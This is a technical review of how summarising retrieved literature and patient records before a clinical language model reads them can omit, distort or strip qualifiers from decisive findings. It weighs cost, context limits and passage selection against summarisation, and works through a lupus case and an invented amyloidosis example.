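# Summarising retrieved evidence before it reaches a clinical language model: information loss, context limits and safety checks

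## What the summarisation step is and where it sits

Clinical AI systems often search medical papers, guidelines or a patient's chart before they answer. They pass the results to a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write replies. Often the search returns more than this model can take in or use well, so another model shortens the material first, which is called the summarisation step. The model that gives the diagnosis then works from the summary, and anything missing from it plays no further part in the case unless something prompts the system to look again.

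Engineers call the overall design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine*, Yang, Wong and colleagues (2025) reviewed 251 medical studies and described the basic version, which indexes a collection of documents, retrieves the ones relevant to a question, and generates an answer from the question and those documents. Later versions add processing steps between retrieval and generation, such as summarisation.

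Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the context window is the most text, in tokens, that a model can take in at once, and that everything the model uses for a query must fit inside it. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) tested a chart-summary tool at UC San Diego that was limited to 8,192 tokens for input and output combined. One physician complained that this left room for only two notes. Current windows are far larger, which weakens the case for compressing text but does not eliminate it.

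The source evidence is the retrieved text before it is shortened. The summariser, a model or sometimes just a rule, shortens it, and the answering model reads the result and gives the diagnosis. The compression ratio is the length of the source evidence divided by the length of the shortened version, so cutting 3,000 tokens to 150 gives a ratio of 20. The ratio measures only length. *KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two compressors on non-clinical text at nearly the same ratio (12.8 and 12.4), using questions with two valid readings. One kept all the necessary evidence in 1.4% of cases, and the other did so in 63.8%.

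### One request from start to finish

*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes the log of a real case from its diagnostic system, Deep-DxSearch. The patient is a 58-year-old man with six months of worsening muscle weakness, double vision, a drooping left eyelid and numb hands and feet. He has protein in his urine and raised protein in his spinal fluid. A muscle biopsy shows inflammation and a few "ragged red fibres", which suggest a disorder of the mitochondria. The confirmed diagnosis was systemic lupus erythematosus, an autoimmune disease.

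Evidence can be lost before any summariser runs, because a query is already a compressed account of the patient. In this case, the answering model first looked up three groups of disease that it had proposed itself, and got back a short list of typical features for each. It then sent a list of the man's findings to a database of past patients. That list left out the protein in his urine, and the matches printed in the log are mostly nerve and muscle disorders, with no lupus among them. A second list included the urine protein and "inflammatory myopathy", and the database returned a lupus patient with both. The two lists differ in other ways and the log is abridged, so the urine protein may not fully explain the new match.

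Next the model searched the medical literature. Its queries included how lupus affects the nervous system when a patient has a drooping eyelid. The summariser receives the source's name, the query and a retrieved document. It is instructed to extract the facts that directly answer the query, keep the ten most important if there are more, add no explanation, and return "no reference" if it finds nothing relevant. In the paper's main text, the summariser condenses retrieved documents routinely, but according to the supplement it is used when the returned text exceeds a length limit. The answering model received a few lines listing the ways lupus can cause a drooping eyelid, and its final list of candidate diagnoses ranked lupus second, after dermatomyositis.

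The summariser does not receive the patient's description. If one of the retrieved articles had contained a sentence on how to interpret ragged red fibres in an inflamed muscle, it would have mattered a good deal for this man. But that sentence would not have answered a question about eyelids, so a summariser that followed its instructions perfectly would have dropped it.

### Two kinds of evidence, three moments of compression

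Such a system can retrieve two kinds of evidence. Medical literature (papers, guidelines, textbooks) describes diseases and treatments in general, while the patient's own record describes one person. Similar past cases belong partly to both kinds, since they come from records but serve as general knowledge about a disease. Research has used the literature more often than records. Of the studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 90 used collections of biomedical papers, 68 used clinical guidelines and 34 used electronic health records.

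Losing a fact from a patient's record is worse than losing a well-known fact from a guideline. If a summary drops the guideline fact, the answering model may have learned it in training, and another retrieved paper may repeat it, but training cannot supply this patient's potassium level on Tuesday. For much the same reason, Man and colleagues gave the people and places in two of their three test settings fictional names, so that a compressor could not restore lost facts from memory.

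Some systems also compress evidence in advance, before any question exists. For common diseases, Zheng and colleagues had a language model condense web pages from sources such as the Mayo Clinic into 142,141 disease-symptom pairs. At lookup, a simple rule returns only the most frequent symptoms of each disease, for example the top ten. A hospital can also compress evidence in advance without planning to. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) point out in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* that language models now write to the health record as well as read from it, so one model's summary becomes part of another's source evidence.

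Per-query compression, as in the lupus case, happens after the search, when the question is known. It produces a query-focused summary, which keeps only what bears on the stated question. This summary suits the question better than one prepared beforehand, but it omits evidence about anything missing from the question.

The remaining possibility is repeated compression during a long run by an agent, a model that works through many steps and calls tools such as a database search. When the agent's history has nearly filled the context window, the software replaces older material with a summary. In the testing software of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, this happens by default at 90% of the window. *Automatic Context Compaction* (Navid, 2025) describes a similar process in Anthropic's developer kit, where the agent continues from the summary of its own history. For patient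 records, *ObGynLongBench* (2026) includes a version that reads the chart in consecutive seven-day windows and updates a rolling summary.

Repeated summarisation creates a further problem: when each summary is built on the last, later steps cannot restore what an earlier one removed. Liao, Xuan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentEHR* that an early result may look irrelevant and be discarded before a later result shows why it matters. They also find that repeated summarisation tends to remove exact numbers.

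### Omitted, distorted, or stripped of a qualifier

A summary can fail to preserve a fact in three ways. The simplest is omission. In the San Diego test, one physician noticed that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the source notes listed it.

Distortion occurs when a summary includes a fact but states it incorrectly. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe a summary that reported a negative HINTS exam as positive. This bedside test of eye movements helps to tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem. Kahl and colleagues describe a summary that confused moderate with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, though their text and table differ on whether the summary overstated or understated the severity.

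In the third case, the summary keeps the fact but drops the words that limited it. Man and colleagues test for this with "conditional evidence", their term for a statement that holds only under a stated condition. Clinical notes are full of such limits, including the dose, the side of the body, the date and the degree of doubt. If a note specifies ceftriaxone, 1 g every 24 hours, a summary that reads "antibiotic given" is accurate but nearly useless for deciding the next dose. The reason a statement was written can also limit its meaning. Liu and colleagues describe a doctor whose only reason for writing that a cancer is unlikely to recur is that the patient keeps asking about it. If the summary omits that reason, a model may infer that the doctor was seriously considering recurrence.

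Researchers classify this third outcome differently. The antibiotic example comes from the scoring rules in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), which class it as an omission. Liu and colleagues treat true information without its context as a form of distortion. The omission detector in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) flags a source sentence only if it supports none of the summary's claims, so a missing value or time does not trigger it. Leaving out the same two words could therefore be an omission in one study, arguably a distortion in another, and no error in the third. Comparing published omission rates therefore requires checking how each study defines an omission.

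### Why an omission is harder to catch than an invention

Summarisers also hallucinate, meaning they produce statements that the source does not support. A checker can find hallucinations by looking for the support for each statement in turn, but an omission leaves no statement to check. Lin and colleagues divide the task of finding omissions into judging salience (whether a fact belongs in the summary) and coverage (whether the summary contains it). Judging coverage is a fairly mechanical comparison, while judging salience requires going through the whole chart and deciding what matters. The charts in their dataset are long, with 2.9 million sentences across 5,000 hospital admissions, or about 580 per admission.

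The checker has the chart, but the answering model usually has only the summary. If the summary doesn't mention a penicillin allergy, the model can't tell from the text whether the patient has no allergy or the summariser left it out.

The loss may not show in the model's answer either. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026), which covers general rather than clinical text, uses the example of an American travel guide that has lost its sentence about driving on the right. One model still answers "the right" because that is its default, so a test that looks only at answers finds no harm. Lei and Liu call this silent evidence loss, meaning that the supporting evidence is gone but the answer stays the same. A second model with a different default answers "the left" when given the same shortened guide.

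### Who reads the summary

Most summaries that researchers have evaluated were for clinicians. In the San Diego test, the physician chose which notes to summarise, could open any of them, and remained responsible for verifying the result. This is a real but imperfect safeguard. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, gave eight physicians a summary and the full chart and asked them questions about patients with heart failure. The physicians relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions, but for only 27.6% of those about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug. They evidently had some sense of when to go back to the chart, and their accuracy did not suffer.

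According to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review, residents at NYU Langone edited AI-written summaries less than physician-written ones, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

A model that reads a summary usually cannot consult the original chart. In the experiments in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), one small model condensed each patient's note to at most 250 words under six headings, then made the prediction from that summary. No clinician reviewed the summaries, and about 6% of them hit the length limit and broke off. These probably lost information on discharge and follow-up, which was the last heading. A doctor would notice that a summary stopped mid-sentence and open the note, but the model had no access to it.

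Some agents have access to the full record. The agent in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) plans and runs a search of the patient's notes, and revises a draft answer as results come in. This access helps, but the agent still needs some reason to search for a missing item.

Error rates for the text of summaries written for clinicians should apply reasonably well to summaries written for a model. A summariser given the same notes, instructions and length limit will leave out much the same things whoever reads the output. However, the rates come almost entirely from summaries of patient records, so they provide little evidence about summaries of medical literature.

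Judgments of harm carry over much less well. Stanford University (2026) reports that Stanford physicians gave feedback on 100 AI-written hospital summaries. They noted omissions in 25% of the summaries but rated 88% as having no potential for harm. The study, as quoted by TechTarget, explains that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review", which no longer applies when no physician reviews the summary.

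What counts as relevant may also change, since the answering model may need a fact that a ward doctor would leave out. *RASPER* (2026) argues that the predictive value of a note summary depends on the task and the patient. In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (2025), model-written summaries gave more space to hormonal and metabolic conditions than the raw records did when the task was predicting pancreatic cancer, and less when it was predicting a transfer to intensive care.

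Few studies have directly measured what happens when one model reads clinical text written by another. Liu and colleagues added an unconfirmed, hedged diagnosis to real hospital records and asked a second model to summarise the stay. The added diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of the new summaries when it commonly accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. The standard quality scores did not detectably change. The insertions were artificial, and a clinician who reviewed 24 of them judged only 14 to be unsupported diagnoses. The model repeated seven of those 14, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

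## Deciding whether the evidence needs to be compressed

A token budget shows whether the evidence fits in the model's context window. Suppose a search returns 20 documents of 3,000 tokens each, or 60,000 tokens in total, and the answering model has a 32,000-token window. If the patient's case and the model's reasoning need 8,000 tokens, 24,000 remain for evidence, so the evidence must shrink by a factor of 2.5. The system could summarise the documents or, if twelve of them are irrelevant to the patient, leave those out and include the other eight in full.

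Claude Fable 5.2, a current model that Anthropic released in November 2026, has a context window of one million tokens, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of measurements by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The same 60,000 tokens fill only 6% of that window, so length alone is no reason to compress them.

Cost might be a reason to compress the evidence. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Reading all 20 documents (60,000 tokens) once therefore costs 48 cents. Summarising them first may not lower the bill, because the summariser also has to read all 60,000 tokens and then write the summary, which costs five times as much per token. The table shows the costs with Fable 5.2 as the answering model. The "mid-priced"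 summariser costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the median prices that Artificial Analysis gives for comparable models.

| Route | Summariser reads and writes | Answering model reads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, 60,000 tokens | none | $0.48 | $0.48 |
| 24,000-token summary by Fable 5.2 | $1.44 | $0.19 | $1.63 |
| 24,000-token summary by a mid-priced model | $0.36 | $0.19 | $0.55 |
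| 3,000-token summary by a mid-priced model | $0.15 | $0.02 | $0.17 |

These sums exclude the cost of the final answer and any reasoning by the summariser. At these prices, a mid-priced summariser saves money on a single reading only if its summary is shorter than 20,000 tokens. When an agent rereads the same evidence at every step, compression saves little on each rereading, because Artificial Analysis lists a 98% discount for text that the provider has already cached. Each rereading of the 60,000 tokens then costs about one cent.

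Writing a summary also takes time, which delays the answer. Fable 5.2 writes about 103 tokens a second. At that speed, a 24,000-token summary takes nearly four minutes and a 1,000-token summary takes about ten seconds. The model already takes about 231 seconds to begin its answer at its most thorough setting. Much of that time is probably spent on reasoning, which shorter evidence may do little to speed up.

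Patient records can be far longer than 20 documents. The 68 Stanford patients in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* had a median of 400 notes each, and one had 9,319. For one question, the earliest supporting fact was 7.2 million tokens back, seven times the context window of Fable 5.2. Some of that record has to be left out whatever the budget, and just filling the window would cost $8 per question.

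### Why text that fits may still be used badly

In 2024, Nelson Liu and others reported that language models have more trouble using information in the middle of a long input than near its beginning or end. Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, cite this "lost in the middle" effect as one reason to select evidence rather than pass it all on. Models from that time are long out of date, so newer measurements matter more.

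*Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) looks for the effect in health records, using six models and 2,196 pairs of instruction and response from MedAlign, a collection of requests that clinicians wrote about patient records. Accuracy was highest, at 59.5%, when the answer lay 20–30% of the way through the record and lowest, at 37.6%, when it lay 70–80% of the way through, so neither extreme was in the middle. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 46 to 71% and 23 to 53% respectively. The answers also seem to have stayed where clinicians originally wrote them, in which case position is confounded with the age of the note and the kind of question. The result is good evidence that accuracy varies across a long record, but weaker evidence for the classic pattern of lower accuracy in the middle.

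Long input can impair a model's performance even when the relevant evidence is well positioned. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding, but not on clinical text. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, although the models could retrieve everything relevant and the input stayed within their stated limits. It fell by a similar amount when the evidence came immediately before the question. The paper proposes having the model recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem. This resembles summarising, with the important difference that the original text stays in the context window.

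Longer clinical records affect some models more than others. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) divides records of 1,420 to 26,739 tokens into four groups by length. The performance of one small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, declined sharply from the shortest group to the longest, while other models were less sensitive to length. The longer records belonged to different patients, so the decline may reflect harder cases rather than length.

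Kaul, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records*, avoided some of that difficulty by generating artificial patients and asking about groups of 10 to 50 of them at a time. Most questions were roughly 64,000, 128,000 or 256,000 tokens long, and performance declined with length even among the strongest models. The length came from wordy medical codes, which each take 8 to 20 tokens to write out, so there was little irrelevant text that could explain the decline. Compression did not solve the problem, and one of the two general-purpose methods the team tried, turning the text into images, made performance significantly worse.

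Other results favour longer inputs. In *CliCARE* (2025), performance on two sets of cancer records generally improved as the input grew from 2,000 to 8,000 to 20,000 tokens. This is consistent with the findings on degradation, because 2,000 tokens of a cancer record omit most of the illness, and the missing facts probably matter more at that point than the added length. Results were more mixed for small open models in *Zero-Shot Large Language Models for Long Clinical Text Summarization with Temporal Reasoning* (Kruse, Hu and colleagues, 2025), where longer windows helped the models take in the record but did not consistently improve their clinical reasoning.

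### Full records against selected passages

A system can also shorten a record by selecting passages without rewording them. In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) measured the potential gain by giving models either all of a patient's notes or only those known to be relevant. On questions that draw on several discharge summaries, Qwen2.5-32B scored 67.9 for correctness with all the notes and 76.0 with only the relevant ones. An LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's output, graded the answers.

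A working system has to search for the relevant notes because nobody has identified them in advance. On records longer than 8,000 tokens, the same model scored 62.5 with the full record and 73.5 with the 15 best-matching 512-token passages. With only five passages, it scored slightly less than with the full record, at 60.4. Retrieving less text is therefore a good alternative to summarising, but it is easy to retrieve too little.

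The full record worked better than retrieval for questions about change over time. AlMannaa and colleagues had a model sort 185 questions on longer records into types, then compared the answers. Among the 41 questions about the order of events or a change between visits, the full record gave the better answer in 54% and retrieval in 37%. This is probably because a handful of passages breaks up the sequence of a long illness, which diagnosis often depends on. Retrieval did better on questions about a patient's status or discharge, by 62% to 28%.

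The Stanford benchmark tested stronger models on 508 questions and measured fact recall, the share of facts in a clinician-checked reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. Searching for passages by similarity of meaning matched or beat filling the context window with the most recent notes, while using 69% fewer tokens. Limiting the search to 50 documents would cut the cost of running the whole benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 by about 86%. The cheaper models gained most, with recall rising by 0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When the evidence lay more than 180,000 tokens back, recall fell by 0.16 with recent notes but did not drop significantly with the search.

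A model can miss evidence that is already in its context window. In one case, a patient had come in with a kidney infection, and the question was about the most recent urinary infection. Given the recent notes, Claude Opus 4.7 mixed up separate admissions and missed the culture report, which named the bacterium and the drugs that would work against it. The report was in those notes, among duplicated text and unclear dates, and the model found it when given the retrieved documents instead.

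Neither approach eliminated omissions. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 with recent notes, reached a recall of 0.78. Recall fell by about the same amount under both approaches when a question required information from several encounters.

Akinrele and colleagues come closest to testing the choice a designer faces, because in one condition they replaced the record with facts that a model had extracted. They asked four small models 1,000 questions about 100 long patient histories, which were artificial conversations based on real hospital records and averaged about 35,000 tokens. Every version except the full history had to fit in 7,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions answerable from the history.

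| Model | Window | Full history | Original excerpts | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 128,000 | 63.3 | 64.3 | 47.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128,000 | 52.1 | 51.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32,000 | 56.9 | 64.3 | 53.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 7.0 | 67.4 | 57.6 |

Averaged over the four models, excerpts beat the full history by 61.9% to 44.8%, but most of that gap comes from Mistral, which gave a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when it had the full history. The two models whose context windows could hold every history did about equally well with the full text and with excerpts. For all four models, extracted facts did worse than excerpts that took up the same space. The extraction was crude, since a very small model wrote at most ten facts per hospital stay before anyone had asked a question. A better summariser would probably lose less.

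The full history's one clear disadvantage was with questions that rested on a premise the record did not support. The models recognised the problem in only 14.8% of these cases with the full history, compared with 28.7% with excerpts and 33.5% with extracted facts. All three rates are poor. Models given more text are apparently more likely to mistake something in it for support.

### Other ways to shorten the evidence

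Removing duplicates is the safest way to shorten the evidence, because hospital staff copy a lot of text from one note to the next. Kruse and colleagues kept one copy of any measurement that appeared in two tables, and kept only the latest of several identical entries made close together. Removing duplicates still needs some care, because two identical potassium results in a day can mean that someone repeated the test.

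A rule can also drop normal laboratory results, as Hager and colleagues did in tests of diagnosis. This saves a lot of space, but a normal result may rule out a disease. In the Stanford benchmark, a report of normal bone marrow function helped shift attention away from a relapse in a patient with myelofibrosis, a bone marrow cancer. Another patient had been admitted twice with normal levels of lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis. One model left out both admissions and listed only the confirmed attacks, which could mislead a doctor about the patient's new abdominal pain.

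Kaul and colleagues found little benefit from reading in parts, where a system works through one portion at a time and combines the results. Two such systems often performed worse than a single reading, and a third, Claude Code, did not improve enough to justify its cost. But they had deliberately chosen questions that are hard to divide, such as finding the most similar patients in a group. A question about one patient's drug allergies is much easier to divide. An agent that searches the record repeatedly is a more flexible version of the same idea, and in the Stanford benchmark it did no better than a single search by meaning. That agent searched by keyword, so a better search tool might change the result.

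### Filtering medical literature

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test on medical literature. Its December 2026 revision supersedes the first version and reports different results. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements about 200 queries, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing examination. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each query with and without retrieved passages. Each query had a list of "must-have statements", the facts that an adequate answer needs, and a passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one of them.

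Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and 31% of the queries had no relevant passage. Together the passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers without factual errors fell from 68% to 62%. When one query asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer.

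If the 60,000 tokens in the invented budget were relevant in the same proportion, a perfect filter would leave about 13,000, which would fit the small window without any rewriting. Real filters are much less reliable. Kim and colleagues trained one on 3,200 expert-labelled pairs of query and passage, and it reached an F1 score of 0.62, where 1 would mean it kept every relevant passage and nothing else. A filter like this also discards some useful evidence.

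The filter's effect on accuracy was modest. Across five sets of medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.9% without retrieval, 56.0% with ordinary retrieval and 57.8% with filtering. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 66.0%, 66.7% and 67.0%. The filter examined the top 256 passages, while ordinary retrieval used the top 32, so part of the gain may come from good passages further down the list rather than from removing bad ones. Searching with the model's own draft reasoning instead of the original question helped more, and combining this with filtering raised the scores to 60.5% and 68.6%.

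The two strongest models scored lower with retrieval than without it. GPT-5.4 scored 82.5% without retrieval, 79.9% with ordinary retrieval and 81.5% with both improvements. Qwen3.5-27B scored 78.2%, 76.2% and 77.2%, in the same order. On published clinical cases from the JAMA journals, GPT-5.4 scored 85.4%, 80.4% and 84.4%. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models' training already covers most of what common medical collections contain, so retrieved passages add little and can still mislead. They point out that this reasoning does not extend to a new guideline, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's record, because the model was not trained on those.

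### Long windows or less noise

There is a good case that long context windows have made compression unnecessary. Most sets of retrieved papers now fit easily, and processing them costs less than a dollar. Giving the model the full text also avoids losing findings in a summary. Models answered questions about change over time better when given full records, and the small models that could fit a whole history in their context window answered about as well from it as from excerpts.

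Removing noise can help even when all the evidence fits in the context window. GPT-5.4's score on the JAMA cases fell by five points after it was given up to 32 passages, far too few to fill a modern context window. Better passage selection recovered four of those points. The missed culture report is a similar failure on a real patient's record.

The second position has better evidence on the narrow point that irrelevant text does harm. But nearly all of that evidence is about choosing passages, and it gives little support to rewriting them. Summarising also removes irrelevant text, but it adds a risk of losing or changing what the chosen passages say. It is therefore sensible to select passages first and summarise them only if they are still too long or have been shown to work worse than a summary.

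A designer can settle the matter for a particular system in five steps:

1. **Length.** Count the tokens in the longest cases the system will meet, after removing duplicates, and subtract the room needed for the case and the reasoning. If the evidence fits, the full text becomes the version that any other has to beat.
2. **Accuracy.** Run the same questions with the full text, with retrieved passages and with filtered passages. For medical literature, add a run with no retrieval, and repeat it whenever the model, the search tool, the collection or the intended use changes, as Kim and colleagues advise. Include questions about change over time and questions that the record cannot answer, since the first kind tends to favour the full text and the second kind selection.
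3. **Cost.** Include what the summariser reads and writes, and count how often the answering model will reread the evidence. A summary that serves many questions may repay its cost where a new summary for every question does not.
4. **Delay.** Time the whole request, from the search to the answer. An extra four minutes may be acceptable in an overnight review of charts and unacceptable in an emergency department.
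5. **Harm.** Ask what would happen to the patient if one finding disappeared, and whether anyone would notice. If a lost allergy or culture result could change the treatment, keep the original wording even at a higher price. When something still has to shrink, start with the background literature and leave the patient's own record until last.

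## How a summary loses rare and decisive findings

In an invented example, a 74-year-old man is short of breath. Hundreds of notes in his record concern high blood pressure and heart failure, and one line from 2019 mentions surgery for carpal tunnel syndrome in both wrists. That line could point to cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle and stiffens it. The same protein can build up in the wrists and press on a nerve, often years before the heart fails. For this man, the line is a decisive finding, meaning evidence whose presence or absence changes the diagnosis or the safe course of action, but a summariser could drop it for ordinary reasons.

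### Findings that disappear

A summariser that ranks findings by how often they appear will keep heart failure that is mentioned throughout a chart and drop wrist surgery that is mentioned once. Repetition mostly reflects how long a problem has lasted and how often staff copied a note forward, and has little to do with diagnostic value. Man and colleagues built part of KEEP-Bench to test this problem, placing some necessary evidence in a single sentence among long passages on other subjects. They also swapped the order of two equally necessary lines of evidence in non-clinical text. Three small models kept the earlier line more often in eight of nine comparisons, by 2.5 to 10.6 percentage points. In a chart that runs from newest to oldest, this bias would make an operation from 2019 more likely to be dropped than a recent finding.

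Models can also leave out particular kinds of relevant fact. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three small models rephrase a collection of 4.6 million hospital notes. The models were told only to rewrite the notes, but their versions were noticeably shorter. They tended to omit medical devices and anatomical spaces, and to add more general clinical terms. An omitted device could be a pacemaker, which a doctor needs to know about before ordering an MRI scan.

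A cap on the number of facts in a summary removes everything ranked below it. If a review article gives eleven relevant causes of breathlessness and amyloidosis is the least common, a ten-fact limit like the one in Deep-DxSearch will cut it from a list ordered by frequency. Allowing longer summaries helps little if the model can't identify which evidence to keep. When Man and colleagues increased the permitted length from half the default to double, the share of summaries with all the necessary evidence rose by 32.8 percentage points for the three strongest models and by 3.9 for the three weakest.

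The query can exclude a finding before any ranking, as the question about eyelids could have done in the lupus case. A query about this man's previous heart admissions would exclude his wrist surgery. Nobody writes a query about amyloidosis until they suspect it, and the line about the surgery was the part of this record most likely to raise that suspicion.

### Findings that stay but change

Replacing an exact value with a word can hide its urgency. Potassium levels of 5.6 and 7.1 mmol/L are both "high", but the second can cause a fatal heart rhythm. The word may also be wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes a summary in which blood pressure "remained within normal limits" on a day when the patient's systolic pressure was abnormally high. The summary omitted the number, so the answering model could not detect the mistake.

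If a summary drops a negation, evidence against a disease can become evidence for it. *NSIDDx* (2026) reports 26 cases in which a diagnostic system turned a negative finding into a positive one. For example, it changed "denied" coughing up blood to coughing up blood, and an unremarkable family history to hereditary fructose intolerance, an inherited metabolic disorder. These errors arose in a step that matches phrases to standard medical terms, but a summariser would make the same kind of error if it shortened "denies chest pain" to "chest pain".

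Timing is also easy to lose. If a patient becomes confused on the second day in hospital, a sedative started on the first day is a more likely cause than one taken for ten years. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) used a language model to build timelines from mental health notes, and human reviewers found timing errors in 50 of the 52 notes they checked. In 151 instances, the model tied a medicine to the hospital admission even though the patient was already taking it.

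Summaries of medical literature can also lose the patients and conditions a trial result applies to. If a drug prevented strokes in people with healthy kidneys and the summary reads "prevents strokes", the answering model may recommend it to someone on dialysis. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 model-written summaries with their sources. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 drew a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" was enough to count as broad, so clinically dangerous cases were probably rarer. The models tested are also old, and the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. However, Man and colleagues found that newer models also often drop qualifiers from non-clinical text.

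A model can also drop the doubt attached to a finding. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, describe a radiology report that offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. A small model's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause.

A summary can also lose decisive evidence when sources disagree. One note in a chart may list a penicillin allergy, while another records that the patient took amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, without a reaction. A summary that combines these into "possible penicillin allergy" omits the evidence a doctor would use to judge whether the patient is allergic.

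In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 3,602 questions, each with a few medical abstracts. Where the studies seemed to disagree only because their conditions differed, the models classified 29.7% of the conflicts as no conflict. Where the abstracts left the disagreement unresolved, the models attributed 34.9% of the conflicts to differing conditions. In these unresolved conflicts, the models reached the conclusion expert reviewers preferred only 4% to 34% of the time, even when the prompt identified the kind of conflict. This last failure is less worrying for a summariser, which can report both sides.

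A summary must keep conflicting views distinct. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) found that summarising conflicting non-clinical reviews in a single step worked for some strong models, such as GPT-5, but not reliably across models. Combining the opinions in an explicit step before writing the summary was more robust.

### Repeated summarising

Each of these losses can happen again when a system summarises its own summaries. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge. Claude Haiku 4.5 increased the expressed certainty in 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. An LLM judge made these comparisons, and people who rated a sample of texts agreed only weakly with one another, so the exact rates are uncertain. The direction of change is clearer,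 because most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

Readers may not notice when repeated processing by models degrades a text. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that small changes accumulated as models repeatedly processed the same text, including through chains of translation. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that people considered text that had passed between models more polished and credible, although it conveyed fewer facts and perspectives. Both studies used non-clinical text.

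Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly small losses add up. Suppose that a diagnosis depends on ten facts and that a summariser keeps each one with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all ten survive is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If a second summariser with the same retention rate shortens the result, it falls to

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

A summariser that keeps 95% of the facts sounds good, but four in ten of its summaries would lack something the diagnosis needs.

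Losses are not independent, because facts from the same document or line of reasoning tend to disappear together. Man and colleagues examined 2,540 cases in which two compressors had both lost necessary evidence. In 62.2% of them, the compressor that writes new text had kept evidence for only one interpretation or perspective. If each of ten facts has a 95% chance of being kept, the chance of keeping all ten could be anywhere from 50%, if no summary ever loses more than one, to 95%, if the facts are always kept or lost together, in which case each failure removes all ten.

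The calculation also assumes that every fact is equally likely to be kept, which is unrealistic for the reasons already described. If summaries keep each of nine familiar facts 99% of the time but keep the decisive finding, the wrist surgery, only 59% of the time, average retention is still 95%. About 54% of summaries keep all ten facts, close to the original 60%, but 41% omit the wrist surgery.

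The second round also depends on the first. A fact that seemed important enough to keep once will probably seem so again, which makes 36% too pessimistic for whole facts. The same may not hold for wording. In experiments by Belem and colleagues, most changes in the certainty of general scientific findings came with the first rewrite, whereas changes to the radiology sentences kept accumulating.

### One missing line in numbers

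The invented patient shows what a single omission can do to a diagnosis. Suppose that 2% of breathless patients like him have cardiac amyloidosis, and that the line about his wrists has a likelihood ratio of 20. This means that such a line is 20 times as common in the records of patients with the disease as in those of patients without it. To update the probability, convert it to odds, multiply by the likelihood ratio and convert back:

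- Odds before the evidence: 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.0204
- Odds with the line: 0.0204 × 20 ≈ 0.408
- Probability with the line: 0.408 / 1.408 ≈ 29%

| What the answering model has | Likelihood ratio | Probability of amyloidosis |
|---|---|---|
| The line about wrist surgery | 20 | 29% |
| No line, and it draws no conclusion from that | 1 | 2% |
| No line, which it takes to mean no wrist surgery | 0.5 | 1% |

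At 29%, a doctor would have good reason to order a heart scan that can detect amyloidosis, but at 1% or 2% most would look for something else. The model in the third row counted a finding in the man's own record against the correct diagnosis, which is worse than missing the finding.

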